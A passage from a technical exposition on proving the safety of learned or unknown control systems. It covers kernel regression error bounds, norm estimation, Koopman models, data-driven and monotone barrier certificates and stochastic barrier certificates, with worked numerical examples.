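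Finite data cannot limit the error without a further assumption, because f could do anything between the measured states. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, assume that f belongs to the family of functions that the kernel generates and that its norm is at most a known number Γ. Without measurement noise, the estimate s then satisfies

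|s(x) − f(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(Γ² − ‖s‖²).

The *power function* P depends only on the kernel and the measured states. It is zero at those states and grows with distance from them.

The proof uses the fact that the estimate s has the smallest norm of any function that fits the data. Measuring f at a new state x and updating the estimate raises its squared norm by (s(x) − f(x))²/P(x)². The updated squared norm can never exceed Γ², and solving for |s(x) − f(x)| gives the error bound.

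For example, with the kernel above and a single measurement, f(0) = 1, the estimate is exp(−x²), which has norm 1. If Γ = 2, the error is at most 0.24 at x = 0.1 and at most 1.61 at x = 1. If Γ = 4, these bounds rise to 0.54 and 3.60. If Γ = 1, the estimate's norm already equals Γ, so the bound is zero everywhere and this one measurement would determine the whole function.

Maddalena and colleagues also prove that, without noise, another measurement never widens the bound at any state. When the noise has a known maximum size, they add one term for the largest effect the noise could have on the estimate and another for the smoothing that keeps the estimate from following the noise. The budget term also grows slightly, by an amount they compute with a convex optimisation program.

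At a measured state, this bound is never smaller than the noise limit, however many other measurements lie nearby. In the worst case, a sensor with a noise limit of 0.1 could read 0.1 too high everywhere, and averaging would not reveal the error.

The resulting guarantee is deterministic, but it depends on the noise limit and the bound on the norm being correct. The noise limit may come from a sensor's specification, but the bound on the norm is much harder to justify.

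### Can anyone know the norm?

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, describe the difficulty of bounding the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS, the family of functions that a kernel generates) as a severe obstacle. They write that reasonable prior knowledge generally gives no upper bound on this norm, so practitioners use heuristics that invalidate all safety guarantees.

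Data alone give only a lower bound on the norm, because the estimate has the smallest norm of any function that fits them. Using this lower bound as Γ would make the square root in the error bound zero, so the formula would wrongly give the estimate zero error.

Wenzel and his co-authors therefore study how the norm of the estimate grows as the samples get denser. They assume that the engineer can evaluate f without noise, as when a network imitates a known controller that the engineer can run at any chosen state. They also assume that f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. Under these assumptions, they prove for a common class of kernels that the part of f the estimate misses shrinks at least as fast as some power of the sample spacing. Their first algorithm fits a curve of this form to the squared norms and computes its limit.

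Suppose that the squared norms are 3, 3.5 and 3.75 at spacings of 1, ½ and ¼. The curve 4 − spacing, which equals 4 at zero spacing, fits them exactly, so the estimated norm of f is √4 = 2 and the error bound becomes 0.5·P(x). The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound instead. It fits the rate at which successive estimates change, then adds up all the remaining changes predicted by that rate.

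The result is still an extrapolation, although the theory gives it a better basis than the earlier heuristics, one of which simply postulated exponential growth. For any finite set of samples, a very smooth function can be zero at every sample and still have an arbitrarily large norm. One example is a tall, narrow bump between two samples. Adding such a function to f changes the norm but not the data, and the smoothness assumption doesn't exclude it. If the true norm in the example were 3 instead of 2, the correct error bound would be 2.29·P(x), more than four times the calculated one. An error bound that uses an estimated norm therefore depends on the samples being dense enough to show the true trend.

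The method also excludes the popular Gaussian kernel, which was used in the single-measurement example. Wenzel and colleagues consider this kernel's family of functions too small for many practical purposes. The family contains only infinitely smooth functions, so it does not include a friction force that reverses abruptly when a wheel changes direction, and no value of Γ is correct for such a force.

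They mention two ways to avoid the norm. One is to use a Lipschitz constant, which other data-driven methods also use to extend a condition from sampled states to all states. The other is to treat f as random, which they consider unsuitable for many control problems because the true function is fixed but unknown.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

If the noise is random with mean zero, averaging helps. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) calls deterministic bounds overly conservative and derives bounds that hold with probability 1 − β over the noise. Each bound is the sum of a term for unexplored parts of the function and a term for the noise.

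A barrier proof needs a *uniform* bound, one that holds at all states at once with probability 1 − β. A bound that holds with probability 99% at each state separately could fail at some state for almost every data set. To get a uniform bound, Teutsch and colleagues cover the states with a finite grid, make the bound hold at all grid points at once, and add a term to account for the states between them.

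The formulas multiply the noise term by a factor that depends on what the engineer knows about the noise. With 1,000 grid points and β = 0.01, the factor is about 5 if extreme values are as rare as in a normal distribution, and about 450 if the engineer knows only the variance. Reducing β to 0.0001 raises these factors to about 6 and 4,500.

These bounds still require a known limit on the function's norm. Treating the noise as random replaces the assumption about the sensor but not this one about the dynamics, so the result holds with high probability only if the limit is correct. Each bound also covers only a single output, so a car with five state variables may need five bounds. With β = 0.01 for each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5%.

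Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, reduce the number of functions to learn, because the safety filter needs only the model's error in dh/dt, a single number at each state and input. They estimate this error by Gaussian process regression, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation at each point, and use the worst value in the resulting interval in the filter. The error may include a wrong estimate of the input's effect, so the uncertainty can grow with the input. Their algorithm therefore measures how the system responds to input in at least one safe direction before it needs to use that direction. In their car-following example, it learns how the brakes respond while the car ahead is still far away.

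The formula for the interval's width is very conservative. With 99 measurements, β = 0.01 and the term for how much the data can reveal set to 1, the interval extends at least 484 standard deviations on each side.

Castañeda and colleagues also assume that h is a valid control barrier function for the true system. They put no limits on the inputs, which makes this assumption easier to satisfy. The assumption would be false for the cart with limited brakes, because the old function p − v²/2 fails once the brakes can be weaker than the model predicts.

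*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to learn a changing disturbance, such as wind on a drone, and bounds the network's error by conformal prediction. The summary describes the result as safety "at all time" and, a few sentences later, as a guarantee with a probability bound under smoothness assumptions. The second description is the accurate one, because the safety guarantee depends on the error bound, and conformal prediction limits errors only with a chosen probability.

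### Koopman models

A *Koopman model* describes nonlinear dynamics with linear equations by adding functions of the state, called *observables*, as extra variables. For example, the system x₁′ = −x₁, x₂′ = −x₂ + x₁² is nonlinear, but adding the variable z = x₁², which obeys z′ = −2z, makes all three equations linear. Lifting also adds variables, but it needs only polynomial equations, which are much easier to obtain.

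A short list of observables is usually not enough. For x′ = −x + x², the equation for x² contains x³, the equation for x³ contains x⁴, and so on without end. Engineers cut the list off and fit a finite model to data. Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of Koopman-based control*, stress that a rigorous guarantee has to account for the error this introduces.

An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *SafEDMD* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2024), gives an error bound of the form

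error ≤ c₁·(distance of the observables from their values at the rest point) + c₂·‖u‖.

This proportional bound vanishes at the rest point when the input is zero, which makes it possible to prove convergence. A constant bound allows errors that push the system away from rest, so with it we can prove only that the state stays nearby. For the oscillator, if the error is at most 0.28 times the distance from the origin, V still decreases at every state except the origin.

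The constants in *SafEDMD* hold with probability 1 − β if the engineer draws the sample states independently at random. They shrink as the data increase and the time step gets shorter. The part that depends on the data is proportional to 1/√(βd) for d samples, so cutting β by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as much data for the same bound. Extra confidence therefore requires far more data here than in the formula for clean test runs.

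This result covers only the error within the chosen list of observables. To bound the total error, Strässer and colleagues must assume that the part of the dynamics outside the list also obeys a proportional bound. This assumption holds automatically if the list is complete, as in the example with z, but for an unknown system the data do not show whether the list is complete. Their guarantee therefore holds with high probability, provided the assumption is true.

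*Neural Koopman Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Zinage and Bakolas, 2022) trains neural networks for the observables and for h together. An SMT solver then looks for states where no input from a finite list satisfies the barrier condition with an added margin for model error. The guarantee involves no probability, but it assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the unknown dynamics and a list of observables rich enough to describe the effect of the input. It also assumes a time step so short that a condition satisfied at one sample stays satisfied until the next. For a sampled controller, this last assumption is part of what needs to be proved.

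### Measured errors

Developers often report a learned model's average error on test data. A barrier proof depends on the worst error, so the average is weak evidence for it. A model with an average error of 0.01 could have an error of 1 at one state in a hundred and none elsewhere. The largest error in the tests is more useful, but it doesn't prove a limit on the error at untested states.

A designer can base the margin on measured error, and this may well prevent accidents. If the largest error in 10,000 tests was 0.05, a certificate that tolerates errors up to 0.2 is more reassuring than one that tolerates errors up to 0.06. But when the margin rests only on measurements, neither certificate proves that the real system is safe, even if the algebra is exact.

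### Certificates trained to tolerate errors

Many neural certificates have no margin for model error. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, point out that existing methods for controllers trained by reinforcement learning give guarantees only for fixed, ideal dynamics. Their robust version requires the certificate to decrease at every state within a given distance of the predicted next state, not only at the prediction. The guarantee is then deterministic for all perturbations up to that size.

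One way to check such a condition is to add Lε to the value at the predicted state, and the other is to search the whole neighbourhood for its worst state. The first is simpler but stricter. For example, let B = x² − 1 and suppose the model halves x at each step. From x = 1 the true next state is at most 0.5 + ε, so the set |x| ≤ 1 stays invariant for errors up to 0.5. On this set L is 2, and the Lipschitz condition 0.25 − 1 + 2ε ≤ 0 allows errors only up to 0.375. The gap can be much larger for a neural network, because the easiest way to get a Lipschitz constant is to multiply the largest gains of all the layers, which often gives far too high a number.

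*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states that a discrete-time system is safe under all allowed disturbances if and only if it has a robust certificate, meaning one that holds for every such disturbance. So if a system is safe for the model but has no robust certificate, some allowed disturbance can make it unsafe. As with ordinary certificates, a robust certificate may exist but be too complicated to find.

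Accounting for errors during training can enlarge the certified region. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a controller together with a certificate that limits the effect of disturbances on performance. They use violations of the robust condition as training examples, then verify the result with α,β-CROWN, a tool that splits the state space and bounds each piece. The certified regions were up to 78 times as large as those from a matrix-inequality method that they derived for the comparison, so the factor may not apply to the best existing alternatives.

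Verification can handle systems with many more variables when the invariant set has a simple shape. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train controllers whose invariant sets have flat faces, so invariance can be verified by checking the signs of certain numbers. Their method scaled to more than 50 state variables in one of two examples.

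In all of these methods, the size of the disturbance is an input to the proof. A designer can also work backwards by finding the largest error a certificate tolerates, such as 0.51 for the oscillator, and then checking whether any method can prove that the error stays below that value.

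## Can samples from an unknown system support a deterministic guarantee?

The margins for model error all start from a model. *Direct* methods don't need one because they check the certificate's conditions on measured pairs of a state x and the state f(x) one step later. From each pair, we can calculate the change in B over that step, B(f(x)) − B(x), without a formula for f.

As with kernel regression, a deterministic guarantee needs an assumption that links unsampled states to sampled ones. Samari and colleagues sort the methods into three families. The scenario approach makes no such assumption and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Lipschitz methods assume a limit on how fast the dynamics vary, and structural methods assume something about the form of the dynamics.

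### The scenario approach

Suppose B is a template with adjustable coefficients, such as a polynomial, and let q(x) be the largest amount by which any of the certificate's conditions fails at x. A negative q(x) means all the conditions hold with a margin. The designer would like to minimise a number μ subject to q(x) ≤ μ at every state, because B is a certificate if μ is at most 0. The scenario approach imposes this constraint only at N states drawn independently at random.

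Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 how far the result extends to other states. Suppose the program is convex and has n decision variables, counting μ. Choose a violation level r and a number β, and take N large enough that

Σ C(N, i)·rⁱ·(1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to n − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. Then, with confidence at least 1 − β, a new random state violates q(x) ≤ μ with probability at most r.

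The sum is the probability that an event with chance r happens fewer than n times in N draws. With n = 1 it becomes (1 − r)ᴺ, the formula for test runs with no failures. Each additional variable requires more samples, because it gives the program more freedom to fit the certificate to the particular states sampled.

For a violation level of 1%, a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶ and ten decision variables, the smallest sufficient N is 3,260. A simpler rule from Samari and colleagues, N ≥ (2/r)·(ln(1/β) + n), gives 4,764. If the designer had fixed the certificate before drawing the samples, 1,375 would have been enough. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, but a polynomial in more variables has more coefficients, and each coefficient is a decision variable. A polynomial of degree 4 in six variables has 210 coefficients, and with μ as one more decision variable the simpler rule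 requires about 45,000 samples.

The violation level remains even if the system is deterministic, because a finite random sample can miss a small region where the barrier condition fails, and that region can be enough to invalidate the proof. Suppose a state between 0 and 1 moves right by 0.01 at every step until it reaches 1. It starts below 0.1, and states from 0.5 upwards are unsafe. Let B be −1 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. B rises only on steps that start between 0.49 and 0.5, which is 1% of the states, but every trajectory passes through that strip and becomes unsafe.

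One remedy is to sample whole trajectories, as *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) does. It bounds the chance that the certificate fails on a new trajectory, which also bounds the chance that the trajectory becomes unsafe within a fixed number of steps T. Because T is finite, B can rise at each step, by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value over the initial states and its lowest value over the unsafe states.

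Their certificates can be neural networks, so the training problem need not be convex, and Campi and Garatti's formula does not apply. Instead, they count the trajectories in a *compression set*, a subset of the data from which the same algorithm would have produced the same certificate. A smaller set gives a tighter bound, but the designer learns its size only after training. Even for a deterministic system, the guarantee is probabilistic because it concerns a new trajectory drawn at random.

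### Covering the space with a grid

A Lipschitz constant can turn finitely many checks into a proof for every state. Suppose that q has Lipschitz constant L, that every state in X lies within a distance ρ of some sampled point, and that q(xᵢ) ≤ −Lρ at every sampled point xᵢ. Take any state x and the sampled point xᵢ nearest to it. Then

q(x) ≤ q(xᵢ) + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ −Lρ + Lρ = 0.

If the conditions hold with a slack of at least Lρ at the sampled points, they hold everywhere. The proof doesn't use probability because the designer places the points on a grid rather than drawing them at random.

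If B has Lipschitz constant L_B and the dynamics f have Lipschitz constant L_f, then L, the Lipschitz constant of B(f(x)) − B(x), is at most L_B(L_f + 1). The designer can compute L_B from the formula for B but has no formula from which to compute L_f, because the system is unknown.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, a grid has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. A simulator that computes a million steps per second would take a hundredth of a second to cover the two-dimensional grid and about twelve days to cover the six-dimensional one. If each axis has length 1, a state can also be up to 0.012 from the nearest grid point in six dimensions, compared with 0.007 in two, so the certificate needs more slack as well as more data.

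Random samples can replace the grid. The scenario theorem limits the violating states to a share r of the space. If every ball of radius ρ around a state contains more than that share, each violating state lies within ρ of a state that satisfies q ≤ μ. Then μ ≤ −Lρ is enough to conclude that q ≤ 0 everywhere. This removes the violation level from the guarantee but leaves β.

Random sampling also takes more data than a grid. Covering a unit square with discs of radius 0.1 takes 64 grid points, while the simpler scenario rule requires about 6,100 random ones (again with ten variables and β = 10⁻⁶). In six dimensions, the grid needs 4.8 million points and the scenario rule about 590 million.

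The condition B(f(x)) − B(x) ≤ 0 has no slack at a rest point, where f(x) = x and the difference is exactly 0, and it has hardly any at nearby grid points. The condition B(f(x)) ≤ (1 − a)B(x) avoids this problem because it leaves a slack of a·|B(x)| at a rest point where B is negative.

### Neural certificates for an unknown pendulum

Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, build the covering argument into the training of a neural certificate and a neural controller. Their program has access to a black box that returns the next state for any chosen state and input. Its loss has three parts:

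- The first penalises violations of the certificate's conditions at the grid points by more than a trainable number η, which plays the role of μ.
- The second keeps the Lipschitz constants of the two networks below limits chosen in advance.
- The third is positive unless Lρ + η ≤ 0, which is the slack that the proof needs.

If training brings all three to their targets, the certificate is valid at every state the grid covers, and no separate verifier is needed. The controller changes during training, so training requires data on where each new controller would take the system. A simulator therefore suits the method much better than a fixed set of recordings.

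Anand and Zamani tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with time steps of 0.01 seconds. The pendulum starts within 12° of upright and must stay within 30°, with similar limits on its angular velocity. The certificate had one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and the controller had one hidden layer of 5. Successful runs averaged 15 minutes on a laptop processor.

The paper uses a covering radius of 0.00016 and limits the Lipschitz constants to 2 for the certificate and 22 for the controller. It assumes that the pendulum has Lipschitz constants of 1.1 in the state and 0.01 in the input. Training ended with η = −0.00076. The paper prints L = 4.2, although its own formula gives 2 × (1.1 + 22 × 0.01 + 1) = 4.64. The condition holds with either value, but the larger one requires η to be at most about −0.00074, which leaves a narrow margin.

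The paper gives the radius of the grid but not the number of samples. A square grid with that radius over the pendulum's two-dimensional domain has about 48 million points. With the same spacing, a system with six variables would need about 10²³ points.

These figures also show that the proof can't cover the whole domain. They imply that B falls by at least 0.00002 on every step that starts from a covered state. A safe pendulum stays in a bounded region forever, and a continuous function can't keep falling by a fixed amount there. Anand and Zamani mention that an equilibrium in the training data can prevent success, and they propose removing a small neighbourhood of it "without any loss of generality". But the proof then omits steps that start in that neighbourhood, so the designer must show separately that those steps don't take B above 0. They don't report the size of any neighbourhood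 removed for the pendulum.

### One trajectory and a rank condition

If an engineer knows the form of the dynamics, a few measurements can determine them completely. For example, the engineer might model the oscillator in time steps of 0.1, knowing only that each step is linear, x⁺ = Ax, where x⁺ is the next state and A is an unknown matrix. One recording gives the states (1, 0), (1, −0.1) and (0.99, −0.19).

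The first step shows that A maps (1, 0) to (1, −0.1). Subtracting the first step from the second shows that A maps (0, −0.1) to (−0.01, −0.09), so it maps (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.9). Every state is a combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so three measured states determine the dynamics everywhere. The designer can confirm that each step multiplies V by 0.91, so the certificate V − 1.6 gives a deterministic guarantee for all time.

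In general, let the columns of a matrix X₀ be the recorded states, those of U₀ the inputs, and those of X₁ the states one step later. The *rank condition* requires that X₀ stacked on U₀ have rank n + m, where n is the number of state variables and m the number of inputs. This takes at least n + m steps, so three for a linear model of the cart. For any matrix G with X₀G equal to the identity matrix, the controller u = U₀Gx produces the closed loop

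x⁺ = X₁Gx.

This formula contains only data and G, so a program can search for a certificate and a controller together without writing down the dynamics. The approach goes back to a 2005 result by Jan Willems and colleagues, often called the fundamental lemma. Samari and colleagues stress that this method often needs only one experiment, whereas the scenario and Lipschitz methods need many separate starts from chosen states, which are hard to arrange outside a simulator.

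The rank condition shows whether the data are rich enough. A recording of the oscillator at rest fails it because every column is zero. The condition does not show whether the dynamics are linear. If the spring stiffens as it stretches, three measured states still satisfy the condition but yield an incorrect matrix.

Short recordings are also sensitive to noise. If the last velocity in the example had been recorded as −0.20 instead of −0.19, the calculation would have given a matrix whose trajectories spiral outwards, although the real oscillator settles down. The opposite error, making an unstable system look stable, is more dangerous. Samari and colleagues note that modified versions of the method handle noise. The guarantee can still be deterministic if the noise has a known limit, but becomes probabilistic if the noise follows a distribution.

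### k-inductive certificates from five to seven states

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the single-trajectory method to nonlinear systems and neural certificates. It assumes that the next state is a weighted sum of functions from a known *dictionary*, such as x₁, x₂ and sin x₁, with unknown weights. If the recorded values of the dictionary functions satisfy a rank condition, one noise-free trajectory determines all the weights. The trajectory needs at least as many steps as the dictionary has functions.

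This gives an SMT solver the formula it needs, and counterexample-guided synthesis can proceed as it would for a known system. The certificates are k-inductive, so B may rise for a few steps as long as it comes back down. Wooding and colleagues tested the method on three systems with two state variables each.

| System | Functions in the dictionary | Recorded states | k | Hidden neurons | Successful round |
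|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Pendulum | 4 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| With exponentials and sines | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

For the pendulum, one figure caption mentions a single retraining instead of eight rounds. The learner trained on 100 points for the polynomial system and 1,000 for each of the others. It calculated these points from the reconstructed dynamics, so they required no further experiments. Anand and Zamani's pendulum needed millions of grid points, and this method needs far fewer because of the dictionary used to reconstruct the dynamics. If the pendulum had friction and the dictionary lacked that term, the certificate would apply to the wrong dynamics.

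In all three cases, the finished certificate failed the ordinary condition that B never rises. Wooding and colleagues conclude that only the k-inductive conditions could have produced a valid solution for the third system. The test does not show this, because it checked only one function, which the learner had trained for the weaker condition. In discrete time, every safe system has an ordinary certificate, though it may be harder to find. Wooding and colleagues also observe more broadly that k-inductive certificates usually took fewer rounds, which is a better reason to use them.

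The third result also covers less time than it seems to, because the method assumes that the state never leaves the region X, here a square from −2 to 2 in each variable. If the recorded trajectory is continued with the true equations, it leaves the square after about 20 steps, and the certificate guarantees nothing after that.

### Monotone systems

In a *monotone* system, if one state is at least as large as another in every variable, then its next state is also at least as large as the other's next state in every variable. Traffic often behaves like this, because extra cars on one road don't reduce the number on the roads ahead.

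If a system is monotone, one simulation can replace a whole grid of them. Suppose each road in a city has a limit on its number of cars, and the simulation starts with every road at its limit and the largest possible inflow. If no road is above its limit one step later, the same is true from every state within the limits, because starting with fewer cars or less inflow never leads to more cars on any road. The set of states within the limits is therefore forward invariant, regardless of the number of roads, and the proof uses no Lipschitz constant.

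In *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates*, Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to more complicated unsafe sets, in which raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. For these sets, they prove that a monotone system is safe under every input sequence exactly when it has a monotone certificate. They can therefore limit the search to networks with no negative weights, which are monotone by construction, and check the conditions only along certain boundaries. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of variables instead of exponentially. They tested the method on a freeway model with up to 1,000 variables, an urban traffic network with 50 and a power grid with 13,000.

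Many systems fall outside this class. The damped oscillator is not monotone, because moving the weight further right makes the spring pull it left more strongly, so its velocity is lower a moment later.

### What if the Lipschitz constant also comes from data?

The main objection to the covering argument is that the Lipschitz constant L_f of an unknown system is presumably unknown too. If an engineer estimates L_f from random samples, the resulting guarantee holds only with a certain confidence, even if the check over the grid is deterministic.

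The objection is correct, and may be too mild. The proof needs an upper limit on L_f, but the steepest slope between two samples gives only a lower limit, because a steeper stretch could lie between the samples. To rule that out, the engineer would need a limit on how fast the slope changes, and estimating that limit from data raises the same problem.

When the constants are unavailable, Anand and Zamani suggest estimating them statistically. The engineer records the steepest slope in each of many random batches, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, and uses the distribution's upper end point as the estimate of the constant. This is a sensible extrapolation, but its justification holds only in the limit of infinite data. With a finite sample, the method does not give a proven β, so the result is weaker than a guarantee with known confidence.

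In their pendulum example, the proof holds with the reported slack only if the pendulum's constant in the state is at most 1.17. The assumed bound of 1.1 was correct, since calculus gives about 1.06 for the simulated equations. But an engineer who didn't know the pendulum's equations couldn't do that calculation, and an estimate about 10% too low could make an invalid proof look valid.

The mildest of several replies is that a bound on L_f is useful even if it holds only with some confidence. If an engineer could prove with confidence 1 − β that L_f ≤ 1.1, then with the same confidence no covered state would violate the conditions, whereas the scenario approach would still allow violations on a share r of the states.

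A stronger reply is that L_f need not come from samples. Engineers can often derive an upper limit from masses, motor limits and the stiffness of parts, and the proof remains valid if that limit is too high. An overestimate only increases the amount of data needed. Doubling L halves the permitted radius, which multiplies the number of grid points by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. A generous limit is therefore practical for a two-dimensional system but may require too much data for a six-dimensional one. Some systems have no Lipschitz constant, such as a walking robot whose velocity jumps when its foot hits the ground.

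The remaining reply is to use a method that doesn't need the constant. Rickard and colleagues argue that their trajectory bounds don't need it, and Nadali and colleagues argue the same for monotonicity. But each method requires its own assumption, which data can sometimes refute but never confirm.

| Method | Assumption | Data that would refute it | Claim for a deterministic system |
|---|---|---|---|
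| Scenario approach | Independent samples from a fixed distribution | Clear patterns or drift in the samples | With confidence 1 − β, the conditions fail on at most a share r of states |
| Random samples with a Lipschitz constant | The same, and a valid L | Two samples with a steeper slope than L allows | With confidence 1 − β, the system is safe |
| Grid with a Lipschitz constant | A valid L | Two samples with a steeper slope than L allows | The system is safe |
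| Single noise-free trajectory | A complete dictionary | One further measurement that does not fit | The system is safe |
| Monotone certificate | Monotone dynamics | Two ordered states whose next states are not in the same order | The system is safe |

Samari and colleagues recommend the scenario approach when a simulator is available and rare violations are acceptable, Lipschitz methods when violations are unacceptable and a valid Lipschitz constant is available, and structural methods when the system's form is reliably known. Of these, the single-trajectory methods are the easiest to test further, because a noise-free recording only a few steps longer than necessary can expose an incomplete dictionary. Testing a Lipschitz constant is harder, because finding a single steep stretch in six dimensions may take as many samples as the grid itself.

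## What does a barrier certificate prove when the system is random?

The certificates described so far require that no allowed disturbance can raise B. No such certificate can prove that a drone is safe in Gaussian (normally distributed) gusts, because the gusts' strength has no upper limit. A *stochastic barrier certificate* instead limits how much B rises on average, which proves an upper limit on the chance that the system becomes unsafe within N steps.

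### Four conditions and a bound

Take a system x⁺ = f(x, w), where the noise w takes a new value at each step, independent of the past and with a known distribution. A function B is a stochastic barrier certificate if

1. B ≥ 0 at every state,
2. B ≤ η at every initial state,
3. B ≥ 1 at every unsafe state, and
4. from any safe state x, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x) + c.

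The numbers η and c are at least 0. The chance of becoming unsafe within N steps is then at most η + cN, so the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − η − cN.

The proof adds an allowance to B that shrinks by c at each step:

Mₖ = B(xₖ) + c(N − k).

In each step, B rises by at most c on average and the allowance falls by exactly c, so the expected next value of M is never above its present value. This makes M a *supermartingale*. If we stop the process at the first unsafe state, or at step N if none occurs, the expected value of M at that moment is at most its starting value, which is at most η + cN. M is at least 1 if the process stopped at an unsafe state and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least the probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps. That probability is therefore at most η + cN.

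Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares a supermartingale to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game. A gambler who has 14 cents, cannot borrow and never gets favourable odds has at most a 14% chance of ever reaching a dollar. Staking all 14 cents on a single fair bet that pays a dollar gives exactly that chance. Kushner also points out that the inequality therefore cannot be improved if all we know is that the process is a supermartingale.

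Kushner used the inequality well before anyone spoke of barrier certificates. His early report *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls* considers a nonnegative function V whose expected value does not rise, and shows that the probability that V ever reaches a level λ is at most V(x)/λ, where x is the starting state. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2004) applied this idea to given sets of initial and unsafe states. Its theorem corresponds to c = 0 and concerns continuous time.

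*Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2019) gives the discrete-time version with c and credits the underlying inequality to Kushner's 1967 book. It states the result for control barrier certificates, so the bound applies to any controller that always chooses an input satisfying condition 4.

### One system, two certificates

Suppose a drone's sideways offset x, in metres, follows

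x⁺ = 0.5x + w,

where w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The controller halves the offset at each step, and gusts then move the drone by about 10 cm. The drone starts with |x| ≤ 0.2, and |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe.

The simplest candidate is B = x². It is at most 0.04 on the initial states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones. Its expected value after one step is 0.25x² + 0.01, which is never more than x² + 0.01. So η = 0.04 and c = 0.01, and the chance of becoming unsafe within N steps is at most 0.04 + 0.01N, or 14% for ten steps. From 96 steps onwards, the bound is at least 1 and therefore uninformative.

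Now take B = exp(30(x² − 1)), which is also at least 1 on the unsafe states. On the initial states it is at most exp(−28.8), or about 3.1 × 10⁻¹³. To find c, we need a standard formula for a Gaussian variable X with mean m and variance s². If 2θs² is below 1, the expected value of exp(θX²) is

exp(θm²/(1 − 2θs²)) / √(1 − 2θs²).

With θ = 30, m = 0.5x and s² = 0.01, the expected next value of B is about 1.58·exp(18.75x² − 30). This exceeds B(x) the most at x = 0, by 0.58·exp(−30), or about 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The bound is therefore about 3.1 × 10⁻¹³ + 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴N, which is less than one in a trillion for ten steps.

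The drone and the gusts are the same as before. The table compares the two kinds of certificate over ten steps at three noise levels. The 30 in the exponential becomes 120 for the weakest noise and 7.5 for the strongest.

| Standard deviation of w | Bound from x² | Bound from the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.065 | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.004 |

Halving the noise from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the bound that x² gives, while switching to the exponential certificate divides it by more than 100 billion. Even with the strongest noise in the table, the exponential gives a smaller bound than x² does with the weakest. A high bound may therefore be due more to a poor choice of certificate than to a dangerous system.

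We can also estimate the true risk for this simple system, because x is Gaussian at every step. The chances of being unsafe at each of the first ten steps add up to at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The exponential's bound is still about 16,000 times higher.

### What the better bound assumes

The calculation for x² uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so its bound holds for every distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. For some of these distributions, the bound is nearly exact. Suppose that at each step w is 1 or −1 with a total probability of 1%, and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1. A drone that starts at x = 0 stays there until the first jump, which takes it into the unsafe set, so it becomes unsafe within ten steps with probability 9.6%. Since η = 0 for this start, the bound from x² is 10%.

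The exponential certificate's bound is tiny because large gusts are extremely rare in a Gaussian distribution. For the noise with jumps, a claimed risk of one in a trillion would be too low by a factor of about 100 billion. An engineer who has measured the variance of the gusts but knows little about the rare strong ones can justify the first bound but not the exponential one.

The bound η + cN also wastes some information, because B usually falls when it is large. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, use bounds by Kushner that take this into account in continuous time. The same reasoning works for the drone. The expected next value of x² is 0.25x² + 0.01, and since 0.25 is below 1 − 0.01, the chance of becoming unsafe is at most

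1 − (1 − η)(1 − c)ᴺ.

This bound gives 13% for ten steps and 65% for 100 steps, where the simpler bound already exceeds 100%. For the noise with jumps and a start at x = 0, this bound equals the true probability at every horizon, so no bound that uses only the mean and variance can improve on it there.

### When the bound covers all time

If c = 0, the bound is η for every N, so it holds for all time. This is possible when the noise shrinks to zero as the state approaches a rest point. Kushner's 1974 example is a feedback system that measures its state at random moments, so x⁺ = Ax, where A is a random factor. Suppose A is 0.4 or 1.2 with equal probability, the state starts at 0.2, and |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe.

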